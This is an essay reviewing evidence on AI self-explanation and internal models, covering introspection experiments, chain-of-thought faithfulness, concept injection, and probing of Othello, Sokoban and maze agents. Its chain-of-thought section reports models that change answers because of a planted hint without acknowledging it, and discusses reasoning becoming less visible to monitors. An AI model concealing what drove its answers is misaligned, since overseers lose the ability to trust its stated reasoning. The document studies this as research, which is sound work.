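An observer who wants to know how an AI system reached an answer can ask it. The reply is behavioural evidence like any other output, but it also describes the hidden process behind the answer. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's descriptions of their own reasoning.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

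In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a useless hint, and all of them credited it with helping them.

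Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice do not observe the process behind it. They judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, and they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant on traits such as intelligence and likeability, and said how each detail had influenced their ratings. A second group, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings.

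For intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the second group's guesses correlated at 0.98. For liking, the readers' accounts correlated at −0.31 with the real effects but at 0.89 with the guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's explanation must be correct and also more accurate than that of an observer who knows only the general circumstances.

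Critics objected that the paper never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report, and they also objected to its statistics. A reanalysis of the job application study found clear evidence that the women did have access to their reasons. Each correlation in that study uses only five details, so by the usual formula, a result of −0.31 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.94 and 0.79.

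Some of the reasons counted as wrong may have been correct. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. To explain their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the pairs and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an intended answer would presumably have given it anyway, and their reasons could have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson concede that other causes may often have mattered more than the ones they manipulated, and that people in the stockings survey may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

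Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats their dispute with K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised debate on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended a narrower use of verbal reports. People who think aloud while they work can often say what they are attending to, even if their later explanations of why they did something are unreliable.

### Adding 36 and 59

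With a language model, researchers can compare an explanation with the network's internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the network out of parts that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features affected which. When the model added 36 and 59, they found two paths working in parallel:

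1. The rough path registered that one number was near 36 and the other near 60, and estimated that the sum was near 92.
2. The exact path registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table then indicated that the sum ended in 5.
3. The network combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it would have worked, but neither path in the network carries a digit. The explanation is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final digit.

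Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the network's connections until its sums came out right, while its explanations imitate those in its training text, so they need not describe how it adds. The model's explanation also resembles the ones people gave for choosing stockings, because anyone could have guessed it without looking inside the network. It would therefore have failed Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test even if it had been true.

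The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the network was doing, so they could have missed a step that carries the 1. But an intervention showed that the network does use the table-like feature they found to work out final digits. The same feature was active when the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

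### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Claude answered first and explained later. Many current models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The network takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can be part of the process it describes.

Researchers often test such reasoning with hints. In the version used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to it, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

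AI systems' accounts of their own reasoning often don't reveal how they work. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The rate varies greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a model has to mention a harmful hint to argue against it but can follow a helpful one without comment.

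Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is not always false, because the model might have changed its answer by chance. Suppose that a model, asked the same question twice without a hint, changes its answer 12% of the time and is equally likely to move to each of the three other options. It will then switch to the professor's option 4% of the time by chance. If it switches to that option 20% of the time when the hint is present, chance accounts for about a fifth of those switches. But if the model acknowledges the hint in fewer than 20% of its switches, chance can explain at most about a quarter of the switches in which it doesn't mention the hint.

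*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for that option, and the arguments it writes down might then decide its answer. The text would leave out why the model started looking but describe the rest correctly. But someone who wants to know whether the hint had any influence needs the part that was left out.

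Another approach is to alter the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut it short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same however much the researchers damage the steps, the model was probably not relying on them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that task difficulty affects how much the written steps matter. A network that can add 36 and 59 internally doesn't need to write anything down for that sum, but it may be unable to complete a long calculation without writing down intermediate results.

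As models improve, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra model can do without written reasoning is "greatly expanded". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves when the underlying network gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture.

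### Planting a concept and asking about it

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, who also led the addition study, devised a test in which researchers know the right answer because they alter the network's activity themselves. They record its activity in response to a word such as "bread" and use the difference between that and its activity for many other words as the pattern for the concept. They then tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its network, add the pattern to its activity on only some trials, and ask whether it notices anything.

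This design is stronger than asking a model how it works. The conversation contains no clue to the planted concept, so an observer who reads it can only guess. A model that identifies the concept more often than such an observer passes the test that Claude's explanation of the sum could not. The trials without an injection also measure how often the model claims to notice a planted concept when there is none.

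Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4.1, which both detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the successful replies mention an injection immediately, before the model has written anything that could reveal the concept. The model is therefore unlikely to have inferred the injection from its own text. The paper also says that the rest of such a reply may be made up.

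*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with two models whose weights are publicly available. Qwen detected as many as 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials and Llama gave none in 50, though a result of zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple".

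Naming the right concept may also be less impressive than noticing the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that if researchers add the pattern for "bread" near the end of the network's processing, it is unsurprising that the network outputs the word "bread". The network can do this without monitoring anything.

A sceptic could also argue that a model says it notices an injection only because the injection disturbs the network and makes it more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking unrelated factual questions during an injection, and concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used stranger questions, including whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In the layers where the original test had worked, the models never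 answered yes to these as often as they did to the question about themselves. A general tendency to answer yes therefore doesn't explain the whole effect in the two models tested.

A model that detects something unusual may still fail to identify its source. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models cannot reliably distinguish tampering with their internal activity from a change in their input text, and *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that they judge the strength of an injected concept better than its source. A commenter on the essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* proposes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A tendency to say yes would not improve the model's score, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The commenter reports that larger models do better on this test.

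A model's internal activity can also show signs of an injection that its answers don't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.2 bits for a perfect answer.

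The blindsight debate offers one explanation for such jumps. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a change to the network raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In signal detection theory, the rates after the change correspond to a sensitivity of about *d′* = 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity but a more cautious criterion, which reported only 10.8% of injections, would give false alarms on about 0.1% of control trials, a rate easy to mistake for zero. So the change may have made the model less cautious but no better at detecting injections. A model's denial, like a cautious blindsight patient's, is therefore poor evidence that its network has registered nothing.

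Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He thinks that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. The companies that own the most promising models do not let outsiders run injection experiments on them, so he argues that researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models are different. The open models still seem to show some real sensitivity to injections, but a model that detected every injected concept might still misdescribe its ordinary reasoning, for example by claiming to have carried the 1 when it added two numbers another way.

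### What a wrong explanation implies

In language models, as in the people in these experiments, the process that produces an answer can differ from the one the explanation describes. A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence against an internal representation. Claude's explanation of the sum left out the rough estimate, but its network apparently made one and used it. A correct explanation would not have been much better evidence, since Claude could have learned it from a text about arithmetic.

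The resemblance doesn't extend to awareness. When a person's explanation leaves out the real cause of a choice, psychologists may infer that the cause worked outside awareness, because they already assume that people are conscious and can generally report what they are conscious of. Nobody has established either for a language model. Calling Claude's method of addition "unconscious" in the psychological sense would suggest that something else in Claude is conscious, and the experiment gives no evidence of that.

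Success at noticing injections doesn't settle the question either. A car can detect low oil pressure and report it with a warning light, but few people would conclude that it is aware of its oil. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection even in people. Some think it is closely related to consciousness, and others consider it an elaborate illusion.

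## What does looking inside the system add?

A network's behaviour, including its reports about itself, often doesn't show whether it encodes a model or whether it uses one. Researchers can test both by reading the network's internal activity and then changing it. The standard example is a small network that learned the board game Othello.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares some distance away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

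In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, using 20 million lists of random legal moves. The network never saw the board or the rules, yet after training its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening, a network trained on the rest still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

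As it processes a game, the network produces 512 numbers for each move in each of its eight layers. Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. On positions it had not seen, the probe got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so training the network had made the board much easier to read from its numbers. This supports the claim that the network encodes the board, but not the claim that it uses this encoding.

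To test whether the network used the board state that the probe read, the researchers picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's internal numbers in small steps until the probe read the disc as black. They did not change the list of moves. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers because later layers could otherwise draw on unedited information. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

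In 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these unreachable boards. It apparently computed its moves from the encoded board, so that encoding is a model that the network uses.

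### Asking a probe the right question

The probe that worked was itself a small network, and a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from any record of the moves. Its success would then show only that the probe had learned Othello. Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a probe on the right answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. A linear probe is less likely to work out the board itself, because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. But Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong.

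Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than the disc's colour, which those probes had been trained to identify. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe can't easily read its colour. The paper's linear probes, trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", were right more than 99% of the time.

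Both teams studied the same network. Under the later definition, which requires a simple and typically linear function, the network would have seemed to lack a world model in 2022 and to have one in 2023. A probe may fail only because it tests for information in a form that the network doesn't use.

Linear probes also make editing simpler. Suppose a network's activity consisted of only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and a probe classified a disc as "mine" when *x* − *y* was positive and "yours" when it was negative. Activity of (1, 4) gives −3, so the probe classifies the disc as "yours". Adding 3 to *x* and subtracting 3 from *y* gives (4, 1), which scores +3, or "mine". Nanda and colleagues did the same with 512 numbers. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, and when they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Yuan and Søgaard (2025)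 also recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy.

### One board, many small rules

These experiments do not explain how the network works out the board. A simple program would go through the game move by move, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, the network applies many rules in parallel, each concerning a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. Other parts of the network respond to how far the game has gone, which is useful because corners are almost never legal moves early on.

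Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer with a short set of conditions about the board. This worked reasonably well for 913 of them. The researchers then switched off the neurons described as detecting one way a move can be legal, such as along a certain diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the network's probability for the move fell by 6.2 percentage points when that diagonal made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different line did. The probability fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the diagonal and 0.8% of those with the other line. The neurons therefore do roughly what their descriptions predict, but the network can usually find the move without them.

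I don't think this is evidence against a world model. Many of these rules either work out who holds a square or use that information to find legal moves, so the network uses them to build and read its board. They are evidence against the idea that the network learned one general rule for flipping discs and applies it everywhere, though even that is unsettled. The interim report could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the local rules, and a commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs.

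The network seems to combine its representation of the board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Few squares are empty by then, and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so the network may be able to find legal moves from a simpler cue than the whole board. But editing the board representation in late positions still changed the moves as predicted, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

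### Plans in a box-pushing game

The Othello network only has to identify which moves are legal now. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable several moves later. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well although it has no separate component for predicting what will happen. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence how it acts.

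They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also output "never". Probes trained on the agent's internal activity did far better than probes trained on the board, so the probes were not simply solving the puzzle themselves.

The decoded answers across the whole board formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in some examples the agent dropped a blocked route and found a longer one. Making the agent stand still for the first five steps made the decoded routes better predictors of its later actions.

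The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they repeated this with random patterns of about the same size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

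| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe's pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's path: probe's pattern | Box's path: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, probably because many kinds of disturbance can divert the agent from the short route. Their success varied greatly from one pattern to another. Without this comparison, the 56% success rate for the box in layer 1 would have looked like much stronger evidence than it is. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing, since random patterns almost never sent a box the long way round. Together, the edits are good evidence that the agent uses the decoded routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, mainly examples in which a better route replaced a poor one.

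### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one word piece at a time, but it can choose a rhyme before it starts a line of verse rather than when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The word chosen in advance had therefore affected the middle of the line as well as its end.

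They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and 70% of the resulting lines ended in the planted word. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always choose a word in advance or their method sometimes misses it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence comes from a small number of examples and a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with a simpler method. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the model's activity at the end of many first lines of each kind, subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average, and added the result only at the end of the first line of a new poem. In one model, this changed the ending of the next line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".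 In most models, edited lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unedited lines ended in the correct one. The effect appeared even in models with one billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

Maar and colleagues also ran a test that used only the models' outputs. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it must already have been leading up to that rhyme. Behaviour can therefore give some evidence that a model looks ahead. The edits also show that the model had already represented the rhyme by the end of the first line.

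### Can an agent plan without a world model?

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studies agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares where they have to find food and water and avoid predators while seeing only the squares around them. The agents first explored in loops from their starting point, then travelled more directly between the food patches they had found. A decoder using an agent's internal activity could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead. The agents had learned to report their current position, but their training did not require them to plan or to predict the consequences of their actions. The researchers conclude that a simple form of planning can arise "without advanced world models".

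Richens and colleagues cite the Othello and Sokoban studies as evidence for almost the opposite view, that agents trained without a world model may develop one anyway. Much of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers use the term for a representation of the current state, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it for a model that predicts what comes next. The Othello experiments tested only for a representation of the current board. Bush and colleagues deny only that their agent has an explicit world model, meaning a separate component, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues seem to mean much the same thing. Both groups found information about the future in their agents' activity.

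The meaning of "planning" varies just as much. Maar and colleagues require only that a model represent a later word and use it to choose earlier ones, whereas Bush and colleagues require it to compare alternatives by predicting their consequences.

Better definitions wouldn't settle whether the foraging agents compare possible routes at all, which is a question of fact. An agent that always heads for the last patch where it found food doesn't compare routes, yet its position would be predictable well in advance. Editing the decoded future position, as Bush and colleagues edited routes, would show whether it affects where the agent goes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish an agent that plans from one that follows a simple rule, and they suggest that planning may not be a yes-or-no matter.

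### A language model finds its way through a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both behavioural tests and probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move towards a goal one square at a time.

In open grids, every move the agent made was on a shortest path, but in the most maze-like grids only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a particular layout. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. However, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short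 paths, it succeeded 71.4% of the time when one path contained a useless key and 75.5% of the time when neither did. That gap could easily be chance, since there were only about 100 attempts of each kind.

The researchers then tried to decode a map from the model's activity before it began to reason. A probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their real positions, but it often missed walls. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map was harder to decode and the next move was easier.

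The behavioural tests showed that useless keys distract the agent, which the decoded maps would not have revealed. The maps suggest a reason for some of the agent's errors. In grids with few walls, 88% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were good moves on the decoded map, but in the most maze-like grids only 37% were. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. An observer who saw only the wrong moves could not have told which explanation was right.

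The figure for mazes is less impressive than it looks, because if one move out of four is best, a wrong move picked at random would match the decoded map up to a third of the time. The agent also doesn't follow the decoded map exactly. If it did, all its moves would be best on that map, but on the smallest grids only 90% were, compared with 97% on the real map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is partly because they had to reduce a blurred location to a single square.

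The researchers also did not edit the map, so they showed that the model encodes it but not that the model uses it. Because the prompt contained the whole grid, finding a grid in the model's activity is less surprising than finding an Othello board in a network trained only on moves. The decoded map is informative because of how it differs from the one in the prompt.

### How internal evidence can mislead

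Probes can find information that a system never uses. In the untrained Othello network, the probe got about 26% of squares wrong, while always guessing "empty" got 47% wrong. That network had learned nothing about Othello, but its random connections still passed on some information about the moves. Researchers therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one, as Li and colleagues did, or the probe with one that reads the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did. Neither comparison shows that the network uses what the probe finds. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the network.

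An intervention can create the effect it appears to reveal. Suppose a maze agent stores a map but always chooses its moves from a list of turns. Amplifying the map's signal enough might override the list and make the agent follow an edited map, even though it doesn't use the map on ordinary trips. Planting "green" in a poem raises the same doubt, since it shows only that a word planted at the line break can control the ending. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence, because it changes the line by removing something that was already there. The Othello edits are also hard to explain as a side effect, since each one had to produce a whole set of legal moves, not just a single word or turn.

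Several descriptions of a mechanism can also fit one network equally well. The four-state machine with the odd-and-even light is a simple case. One researcher might say that it counts from 0 to 3 and starts again, and another that it has two switches, one that flips at every press and one that flips at every second press. Both descriptions predict what the light will do and what will happen if the machine is moved from any state to any other, so no intervention on its states could decide between them. In a large network, researchers also have to choose which units to group together and what to call them, so many more descriptions are possible.

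If an agent acts sensibly for the edited world after an edit, researchers treat this as evidence that it has a world model. Richens and colleagues object that this inference "risks circular reasoning". Richens and Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent which adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, so assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to edits is close to assuming that it has a world model.

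This would be a serious problem if researchers assumed that the agent would respond sensibly, but in the Othello experiments they measured the network's response. It could have kept its old moves or produced nonsense. The objection is stronger when researchers search for edits that work. For example, Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering produced the intended effect most strongly for each model and pair of rhymes. If researchers try enough layers, positions and steering strengths, some edit may succeed by luck, so they need to confirm it on new cases.

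A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have a model but plan badly with it. For the same reason, Richens and colleagues accept that probes may find a model that their extraction method misses.

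## How much should behaviour count, and should interpretation begin with it?

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of most commercial AI systems, so they often have only behavioural tests to rely on. How much a passed test should change their minds depends partly on how often systems without an internal model would also pass. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system uses an internal model of some task, and the system then passes a test. Of 100 systems like it, 20 would use a model and 80 would not. If systems with a model pass 90% of the time and the others pass 60% of the time, 18 systems with a model and 48 without one would pass. The probability that the system uses a model would then rise from 20% to only 27%, because 18 of the 66 that passed have one. If systems without a model pass just 10% of the time, only 8 of them would pass, and the probability would rise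 to 69%.

The observer sees the same thing in both cases, namely a pass. The difference lies in how well a system without a model would have done. The starting probability matters just as much:

| Starting probability of a model | After a pass, if 60% of systems without a model pass | After a pass, if 10% of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

An observer can learn more from an easy test when the system fails than when it passes. Failing the first test would lower the probability that the system has a model from 20% to 6%. But this assumes that systems with a model nearly always pass, and they may not, since the taxi network had a good map and still lost its place. If only 65% of systems with a model would pass, a failure would lower the probability only to 18%.

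Repeating an easy test may not help much either. Five passes would raise the probability to 65% if the results were independent. But if every system that passes once keeps passing, perhaps because it has memorised the answers to questions of that kind, the last four passes leave the probability at 27%.

### Morgan's canon and the fear of seeing minds everywhere

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony learn the trick through a long series of accidents, but a visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

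The canon is sound advice about rival explanations. Trial and error would very probably have taught Tony to open the gate eventually, so his success was weak evidence of understanding. Taken literally, though, the canon means preferring the lower faculty whenever it *can* explain the action, however badly. If understanding would produce an action 90% of the time and trial and error only 10%, the action favours understanding by nine to one. Someone could still reject understanding as the explanation, but only if they started with a low enough probability for it. Morgan later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when independent evidence shows that the animal has the faculty, and such evidence is in effect a reason to start with a higher probability.

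*The Mimicry Trap* describes an experiment that tested a lower explanation, copying, instead of assuming it. Bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. A bee that merely copied would have moved the same ball, but the observers rolled a closer one. The paper also cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks simplicity can favour the higher explanation. He finds it simplest to assume that two related species have similar motives when they behave alike in similar circumstances. This is a good reason to treat the higher explanation as more probable from the start for chimpanzees, but it doesn't apply to chatbots, which share no ancestor with people.

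The usual worry about machines is that people credit them with abilities they lack. In the 1960s some users treated ELIZA, a very simple program, as though it were a real therapist. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a rule that he finds in the work of several critics of AI. Under this rule, behavioural tests provide no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless the system has some feature that theory connects with that ability. For the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the feature is grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to.

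Rushing proves that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose that a system's chance of understanding language depends on grounding and on a conversation test as follows:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| With grounding | 80% | 60% |
| Without grounding | 20% | 10% |

Under the rule, if nobody knows whether a system has grounding, its test result should not change the chance that it understands. If that chance is, say, 40% whether a system passes or fails, then a third of the systems that pass must have grounding, and three fifths of those that fail. Failing the test would therefore be evidence *for* grounding, even for a dustbin that doesn't respond to questions.

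Rushing also rejects a milder rule, on which behaviour provides very little evidence. He argues that it usually has the same absurd consequence, which its supporters can avoid only by supposing that nearly everything passes. But someone who thinks grounding is rare can avoid it in another way. Suppose half of all systems pass, and that 2% of those that pass have grounding, against 1% of those that fail. Grounded systems understand language 90% of the time if they pass and 30% if they fail, and ungrounded systems almost never do. The chance of understanding is then about 1.8% for a system that passes and 0.3% for one that fails. Understanding is six times as common among the systems that pass, but it remains unlikely because it was unlikely to begin with. It is therefore reasonable to guard against over-attribution by starting with a low probability, which enough good evidence can overcome.

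The critics often have a better argument than the rule. A DeepMind program learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. According to a popular video, the program realised that the best method was to dig a tunnel through the wall. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that it had learned only what to do in particular situations, and that programs of this kind failed when researchers changed their games slightly. He gave a rival explanation and a test on which a program that worked that way would do worse. Rushing similarly recommends that researchers ask how each plausible mechanism would have produced the behaviour, and that they revise their theories of cognition when a system does something those theories made unlikely.

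### Is behaviour enough without a theory?

Palminteri and Wu, in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, defend inferring consciousness from behaviour. They write Bayes' rule as

*P*(*Z* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*X* | *Z*) × *P*(*Z*)

The probability that a system has a hidden property *Z*, given its behaviour *X*, is proportional to the probability of *X* if the system has *Z*, multiplied by the starting probability of *Z*. They would apply this rule to people, animals and machines, but with different starting probabilities. They think current language models are probably not conscious in the richer sense.

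Vorobeva and colleagues reply that behaviour cannot single out any internal property unless we already know something about how the system works. We can infer mental states from what people do because human minds work in broadly similar ways and because we can rule out that anyone is looking up answers in a giant table. A computer program, however, might produce the same behaviour in almost any way.

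The formula shows what they disagree about. Turning the result into a probability requires one more number, the chance of the behaviour without *Z*, which was 60% or 10% in the first example. We have good reason to think this chance is often low for people, but we can't determine it for an unfamiliar program from its behaviour alone. Vorobeva and colleagues are therefore right that the inference needs some theory of the system. But behaviour can be useful before that theory is complete, because even a rough estimate of this chance lets a result provide some evidence.

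The two sides are also closer than they first appear, because Palminteri and Wu count brain recordings as observable evidence. They discuss the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary Super-Super-Spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A visiting scientist would conclude that they feel none, which Palminteri and Wu consider justified, though false. They add that recordings of the Spartans' brains would eventually correct the mistake. But brain recordings are internal evidence, so the example shows a limit of behaviour. Vorobeva and colleagues mention a real counterpart, locked-in patients, who may be conscious but unable to move. For these patients, too, only internal measurements can provide evidence of consciousness.

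Both papers are about consciousness, but the argument about the missing number applies to any internal property, including an internal model. For internal models, researchers can estimate that number. They can take systems whose workings they can inspect, use probes and edits to find out which ones use a model, and count how often the others pass a given test. The estimate might still be wrong for a system built very differently from the ones inspected. Nobody can make such an estimate for consciousness, because there is no agreed internal sign of it to check against. Palminteri and Wu's doubts about conscious language models don't apply to internal models, since a system can use one whether or not it is conscious.

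Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that AI researchers are repeating the mistake of the early 20th-century behaviourists, who accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. A model could score 86% on a test of academic knowledge by reasoning, by memory or by exploiting quirks in the questions, so it takes further evidence to show that the model understands the subject. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, likewise urges researchers to stop chasing high scores and study the mechanisms behind them.

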